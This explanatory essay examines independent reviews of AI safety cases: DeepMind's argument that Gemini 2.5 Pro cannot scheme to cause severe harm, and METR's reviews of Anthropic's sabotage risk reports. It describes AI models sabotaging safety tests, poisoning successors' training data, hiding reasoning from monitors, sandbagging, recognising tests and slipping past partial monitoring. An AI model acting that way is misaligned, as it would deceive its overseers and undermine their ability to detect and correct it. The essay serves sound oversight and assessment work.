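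Assessors next check the exact wording of the claim. In DeepMind's diagram, the top claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but the text covers only harm through scheming, and the abstract uses "almost certainly incapable" instead of "could not". Someone who read only the diagram would think that tests of stealth had ruled out harm from ordinary mistakes. The reviewers also had to define severe harm themselves, as more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

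The assessor then asks which system the claim is about. "Gemini 2.5 Pro" could mean the model alone or the model with its instructions, memory, tools, monitors and the people who check its work. The team drew its own diagram of the larger system, with 11 components, and concluded that DeepMind's tests covered only one, the model. The other components matter because they can supply what the model lacks. Instructions may tell the model where it is running, and a monitor that checks steps one at a time may miss a series of steps that each look harmless.

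It was just as unclear where the model would be used, because "internal deployment" could mean within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Search. DeepMind limited the claim to four months but set no measurable condition for ending it early. During those months, its engineers would be trying to improve planning and awareness of context, which users want but a scheming model would also need.

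### The reviewers' own list of ways to cause harm

An assessor who starts from the developer's list of dangers will probably miss what the developer missed. The reviewers therefore drew up their own list and compared it with DeepMind's three kinds of sabotage. They worked out four routes to severe harm in detail. In one, a model that helps write DeepMind's safety tests quietly loosens a scoring threshold, and months later a more capable successor passes a test it should have failed. In another, the model has no bad aims, but engineers hand it so much work that nobody understands the system well enough to notice a fault.

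Harm can also begin when an engineer lets a coding agent change the settings of a live service used by airlines and hospitals. The automatic checks pass, a colleague approves the change, and the service later fails under normal load. The agent can cause this failure without stealth or situational awareness, so showing that it lacks both does not reduce the risk.

This shows that the top claim in the diagram needs narrower wording or more evidence, but it doesn't refute DeepMind's argument about scheming, which concerns deliberate harm. The reviewers judged such accidents moderately plausible without extra safeguards, but they had no data on how often agents get such access.

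### The validity of each step

Two reviewers then went through the argument step by step, each taking one branch and afterwards criticising the other's work. They published a list of 20 defeaters. DeepMind had already noted 10 of them, including that a model may act too fast for people to intervene. DeepMind thought its case would still hold in the near future, but it neither estimated the risk from these doubts nor explained why that risk was acceptable. They therefore remained open defeaters rather than residual doubts by the standard of Assurance 2.0. The team didn't try to calculate confidence in the top claim, because a calculation is of little use while the argument has open gaps.

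The most important gap was in the support for the premise that a model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans. This premise depends on the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind's diagram labels the evidence for that claim "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing models with employees.

They then looked for counterexamples and found two costly failures in which nobody at the company had to hide anything. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and the reviewers cite an estimate that it cost the UK alone $2 billion or more. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code, sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

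Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, so CrowdStrike is the better example. The oversight that failed to stop CrowdStrike's update might equally have failed to stop a deliberately harmful one, although DeepMind could object that both incidents were accidents and its case is about sabotage. A model in the same position would have needed to get only one bad change accepted, which takes less than the long-term concealment that DeepMind's threshold implies.

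The reviewers also read the works that DeepMind cites. DeepMind cites two sources for its claim that situational awareness is necessary, but one of them also describes failures that don't require it, such as a model learning to exploit the way its developers score it. An assessor who only checked that each claim had a citation would miss this.

### One question for each kind of evidence

After checking the logic, the assessor checks whether each item of evidence fits its claim. Every method has a point where it is easy to overestimate what it shows, and an assessor who is short of time can start with the question in the middle column.

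| Evidence | Question | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Who checked the assumptions and the property? | Every proof about some SSH code succeeded, although its formula for the keys was wrong |
| Sampled tests | Where did the sample come from? | A robot that passes in a dry place misses more obstacles where it often rains |
| Simulation | Who chose the scenarios? | Scenarios from accident records omit dangers that human drivers know how to avoid |
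| Field data | What has changed since? | After one software release, Waymo's cars began to drive past stopped school buses |
| Process records | Which version do they describe? | The team tested one version and released another |
| Expert judgement | What did each expert say before hearing the others? | A group agrees because its members followed a senior colleague |

The evidence itself seldom shows whether a method's limits were respected. A report of 3,000 tests without a failure looks the same whether the test pictures came from real roads or from a manufacturer's catalogue. The assessor has to find out from a person or a record outside the report, and if there is no such source, the question becomes an open defeater.

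When tests measure what a general-purpose model can do, the assessor checks whether the tasks represent the real ability and whether the model performed as well as it could. DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was holding back, so the reviewers treated the model's scores as a lower limit on its abilities. They also judged how strongly the tests supported narrower and broader claims, using the idea behind a confirmation measure but giving their answer in words instead of numbers.

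| Claim | Stealth tests | Situational awareness tests |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks are a good proxy for the ability | Moderate support | Weak support |
| The model does poorly on the tasks | Moderate support | Moderate support |
| The model lacks the ability that matters in real use | Weak support | Weak support |

Only two of the five stealth tests gave much support to DeepMind's claim. In one, the model has to hide the evidence after doing something it shouldn't, and in the other it has to phrase forbidden content so that a monitor misses it. A model that lacks stealth would fail both, and there are few other reasons a model would fail them. The long game is less informative because a model can also lose it through poor planning. The other two tests, including the one in which models swayed people's decisions, counted weakly against the claim.

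The reviewers gave no numbers because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. They also thought the real disagreement was about whether the tasks resemble deployment, which a more exact calculation would not settle. The two people who did the weighing found it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but said that its outputs "were not directly useful". They recommend it if time permits. That seems fair, because anyone who notices that nine of the 11 awareness tests are variations on one task will reach much the same verdict without a formal method. The bottom row of the table is still worth having, since DeepMind's argument depends on that row, not the ones above it.

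### Arguing the opposite

Near the end of the review, the team wrote counter-cases, which are structured arguments against the safety case with their own claims and evidence. The team used them to argue that DeepMind's evidence doesn't justify the conclusion that Gemini can't cause severe harm, not to show that it will. The team started from a range of ideas and developed the three most promising.

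In one counter-case, about the tests, the reviewers object that, besides the doubts about holding back and narrow tasks, DeepMind relied almost entirely on one kind of evidence without arguing that it was sufficient. They say that systems able to cause severe harm typically have to demonstrate failure probabilities of around 1 in a billion, which no known method of testing from the outside can do. That figure comes from conventional safety-critical systems, and nobody has established the right figure for a model inside a company. But a few dozen trials of each task would fall far short of demonstrating even a much less demanding target.

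DeepMind also assumes that people will watch the model at least as closely as they watch employees, but it doesn't say who approves the model's actions, how quickly they can stop it or what happens when they disagree. Reviewers who receive a lot of AI-written code get tired and learn to trust it. If a model also helps to write the monitors, the oversight depends partly on the model it is supposed to check.

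The last counter-case is about missing process evidence. The team found no records showing that test results still applied after an update, no independent check of the software that runs and scores the tests, no description of who could stop a release for safety reasons, and nothing about the competence of the testers. The reviewers consider any one of these gaps enough to undermine confidence in the deployment, which is too strong for some of the gaps. A tester whose competence is undocumented may still have done the test correctly. The lack of records after an update is more serious, because the results may describe a different model.

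A counter-case is most useful when the developer answers it, but here the exchange ended with comments on a draft. The reviewers say that with closer contact they could have sent the case back early and asked for the missing system description and hazard analysis, instead of spending weeks on their own versions. They want developers to state what evidence would overturn the conclusion, explain how they chose the pass marks and supply examples of failures and near misses. If something must stay secret, the developer should at least say that it exists and what part it plays in the argument. The reviewers also recommend that a safety case name the organisation as its author, not individual employees, because people find it uncomfortable to criticise colleagues and to be criticised by them.

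### Reviews with more access

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had much closer contact with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, when it reviewed several of the company's reports. The first review was the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by sabotaging work, for example by planting flaws in code or poisoning the training data of later models. METR read the unredacted report and an internal review by a separate Anthropic team, and agreed that the risk was low.

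METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its assessment would depend on. One was that nobody had penalised the model in training for writing thoughts about deception or other misbehaviour, since a model under such pressure may learn to leave these thoughts out of its written reasoning. Anthropic first answered that pressure on the written reasoning had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Reviewers with only the published documents could hardly have discovered this.

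The correction affected one of Anthropic's three main claims, that the model could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR mostly agreed with the claim but thought a model might be able to have simple thoughts, such as recognising a test, without writing anything down.

Even with its access, METR could not verify everything. It asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers to the checklist, which is a good way to detect misleading answers. By the time of publication it had conducted one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistency. It could not directly check Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the models.

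METR grades each claim separately on the information provided, the rigour of the reasoning and how far METR agrees with it. It also sorts its objections by whether they would change the main conclusion, so a long list of small faults doesn't look like a refutation. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The final version, written after Anthropic had changed its report, listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. One remaining objection was that Anthropic should say which evidence is critical, meaning evidence that would change the conclusion if it turned out differently. The removal test would identify that evidence.

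### When the conclusion is sounder than the argument

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions over three weeks. It again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misbehaviour was very low, but marked itself "uncertain" about the supporting claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. METR expected the model to recognise that many of the test scenarios were artificial, and Anthropic had not examined in depth how this affected the model's behaviour.

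METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. This field data made up for some of the weakness in the tests. Relying on it was reasonable for a review in March, but nobody has such data when deciding whether to release a model. A few weeks without a major incident are also much better evidence that a model doesn't misbehave clumsily than that it isn't waiting for an opportunity to misbehave.

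The review shows why the question about expert judgement matters. To argue that Opus 4.6 could not do the work of a junior researcher, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of its staff. None of the 16 participants believed that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. But according to Anthropic's documentation, three had at first called this likely and two had thought it already possible. All five changed their answers after someone followed up with them. METR warned that the follow-up may have put pressure on them, but it didn't know enough about the process to say how much.

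The survey is weak evidence even at face value. If the 16 were a random sample, up to 17% of the staff could still hold the opposite view, at 95% confidence. Even a perfect survey would measure what employees believe, which is only a proxy for what the model can do. In a later review of another Anthropic report, METR (2026) cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It added that AI could speed up research substantially before it fully replaces any researcher, a possibility that Anthropic's argument missed.

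METR also looked for gaps in Anthropic's checks. An automatic scan for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power had failed on 4% of the tasks. Anthropic told METR that people had reviewed these tasks and found nothing more worrying than in the rest, which largely resolved the concern. Monitoring of the coding tool Claude Code covered only 10% of its use, so finding no sabotage there is weak evidence that none occurred. Even if that 10% were a random sample and the monitor caught every act of sabotage in it, a single act would have a 90% chance of going unseen, and ten separate acts would have about a one in three chance of all going unseen.

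Anthropic privately told METR that its own experiments on whether the model could complete a secret side task unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered errors in Anthropic's other experiments. An assessor should treat any such correction as evidence about the process that produced the result, as well as about the result itself.

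### Access and the power to publish

More access usually comes with conditions. Anthropic could veto publication of METR's March review, though it only had METR reword one minor point. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under a similar veto when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and they saw nothing beyond the company's internal report. Anthropic removed nothing from their review.

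The terms were different in November 2026, when METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR received extensive private data. Anthropic could no longer block the assessment but could redact private information, and METR could disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that they did, and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers.

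| Review | What the reviewers saw | What the developer could do before publication |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's case, April 2026 | Published documents | Comment on a draft |
| METR, October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal documents, written answers, one interview | Check for confidential information; changed nothing |
| METR, March 2026 | Unredacted report, internal review, many written answers | Veto or redact; had one point reworded |
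| Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026 | Internal report only | Veto or redact; did neither |
| METR, November 2026 | Internal report and extensive private data | Redact; removed most of the key evidence |

The first and last rows show a trade-off between how much assessors see and how much readers can check. Anyone can check the criticism of DeepMind's case against the published paper, but the reviewers may have missed whatever DeepMind didn't publish. In November, METR saw far more, but its readers have to take its word for what the evidence showed. Those readers are relying on expert judgement instead of measurements, so they need to ask about METR's record and independence rather than about the data.

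METR used its access to disagree publicly with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Whether safety cases and their assessment work

Leveson argues that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and interpret doubtful results in its favour. Haddon-Cave made a similar complaint about the Nimrod safety case. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins report in *Safety Cases* that critics including Leveson have suggested that safety cases might do harm even if they cost nothing. The three consider the charge of confirmation bias credible, even though they are from the University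 of York, where much of the method originated.

They also reject the criticism that engineers write safety cases only after the system is finished, pointing out that the early research called for writing them alongside the design. But engineers may not follow that advice, and Hawkins himself later listed after-the-fact assurance among the weaknesses of current practice.

There is little evidence that safety cases improve safety. Habli and his co-authors found very little research on the question, and they consider accounts of successful projects, such as one about the Channel Tunnel, little more than detailed anecdotes. The main study, which NASA published in 2017, drew on earlier literature and on interviews in which people reported on their own work. Safety cases also take money and attention that companies could spend on other precautions, and some engineers think detailed, compulsory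 standards for each industry would be a better use of both.

They reply that hardly any safety activity has better evidence behind it. Serious accidents are rare, companies seldom share their safety cases, and no manager will pay to develop the same system twice for an experiment. They therefore want researchers to compare safety cases with realistic alternatives and study how the cases affect engineers' work, instead of asking whether the cases have any effect at all.

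Habli and colleagues sketch a study of aircraft software that would compare a full safety case, a detailed hazard log and the documents that DO-178C requires. Researchers would use interviews, surveys and observation to find out how well the engineers understood how software failures contribute to hazards, then count safety events over five years. Habli and colleagues suggest that a clearer argument might make little difference to conventional brake software but might reduce safety events in software that steers an unmanned aircraft along a taxiway. Five years would probably produce too few events to support firm conclusions. The interviews would give results sooner, but they would use engineers' understanding as a proxy for safety.

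Habli and his co-authors raise the possibility that safety cases work because writing them by hand makes engineers think about their system. If so, automating the work could remove the benefit. Barrett and colleagues similarly worry that a coherent safety case used to be good evidence that the people behind it understood the system, but an AI model can now write one that nobody understands.

Barrett and colleagues propose that the decision-maker should also write a short safety case about their own understanding of the decision, the way it was framed, the system and the safety argument. For each, the decision-maker must be able to explain it, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it, and must list what they don't understand and whether that matters. Barrett and colleagues have devised tests for these abilities but have not yet tried them on anyone. An assessor could start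 by asking the executive who signs which claims would fail if the simulation turned out to be wrong.

The reviews of DeepMind and Anthropic show that outsiders can find real faults. The team that reviewed DeepMind listed ten doubts that the company had not recorded, and a question from METR led Anthropic to correct its own answer. But nobody knows what share of the faults the reviewers found. People who try to break an argument will nearly always find something wrong with it, so a list of objections, long or short, doesn't show whether the system is dangerous or safe.

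Researchers could estimate that share by planting mistakes in a safety case and giving it to several teams, just as developers plant misbehaviour to test a monitor. If one team used a formal method and another simply read carefully, the comparison would also show what the method adds. This would be useful to know because many of the DeepMind reviewers' concerns had come up on first reading.

### Who can refuse permission

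Even a good assessment has little effect if nobody has to act on it. In Britain, new defence, nuclear and rail systems need a safety case before they can be approved, so an assessor who isn't convinced can keep a system out of use. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case had no such power. DeepMind expected the case to cover immediate successor models for four months, but the review was published 11 months after the case. METR's review of Opus 4.6 was published when the model was already in public use.

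California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, deals mainly with disclosure. It requires the largest developers of the most capable AI models to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to what extent outside evaluators took part. As signed, it doesn't require them to use outside evaluators, so a developer could comply by reporting that none had examined its model.
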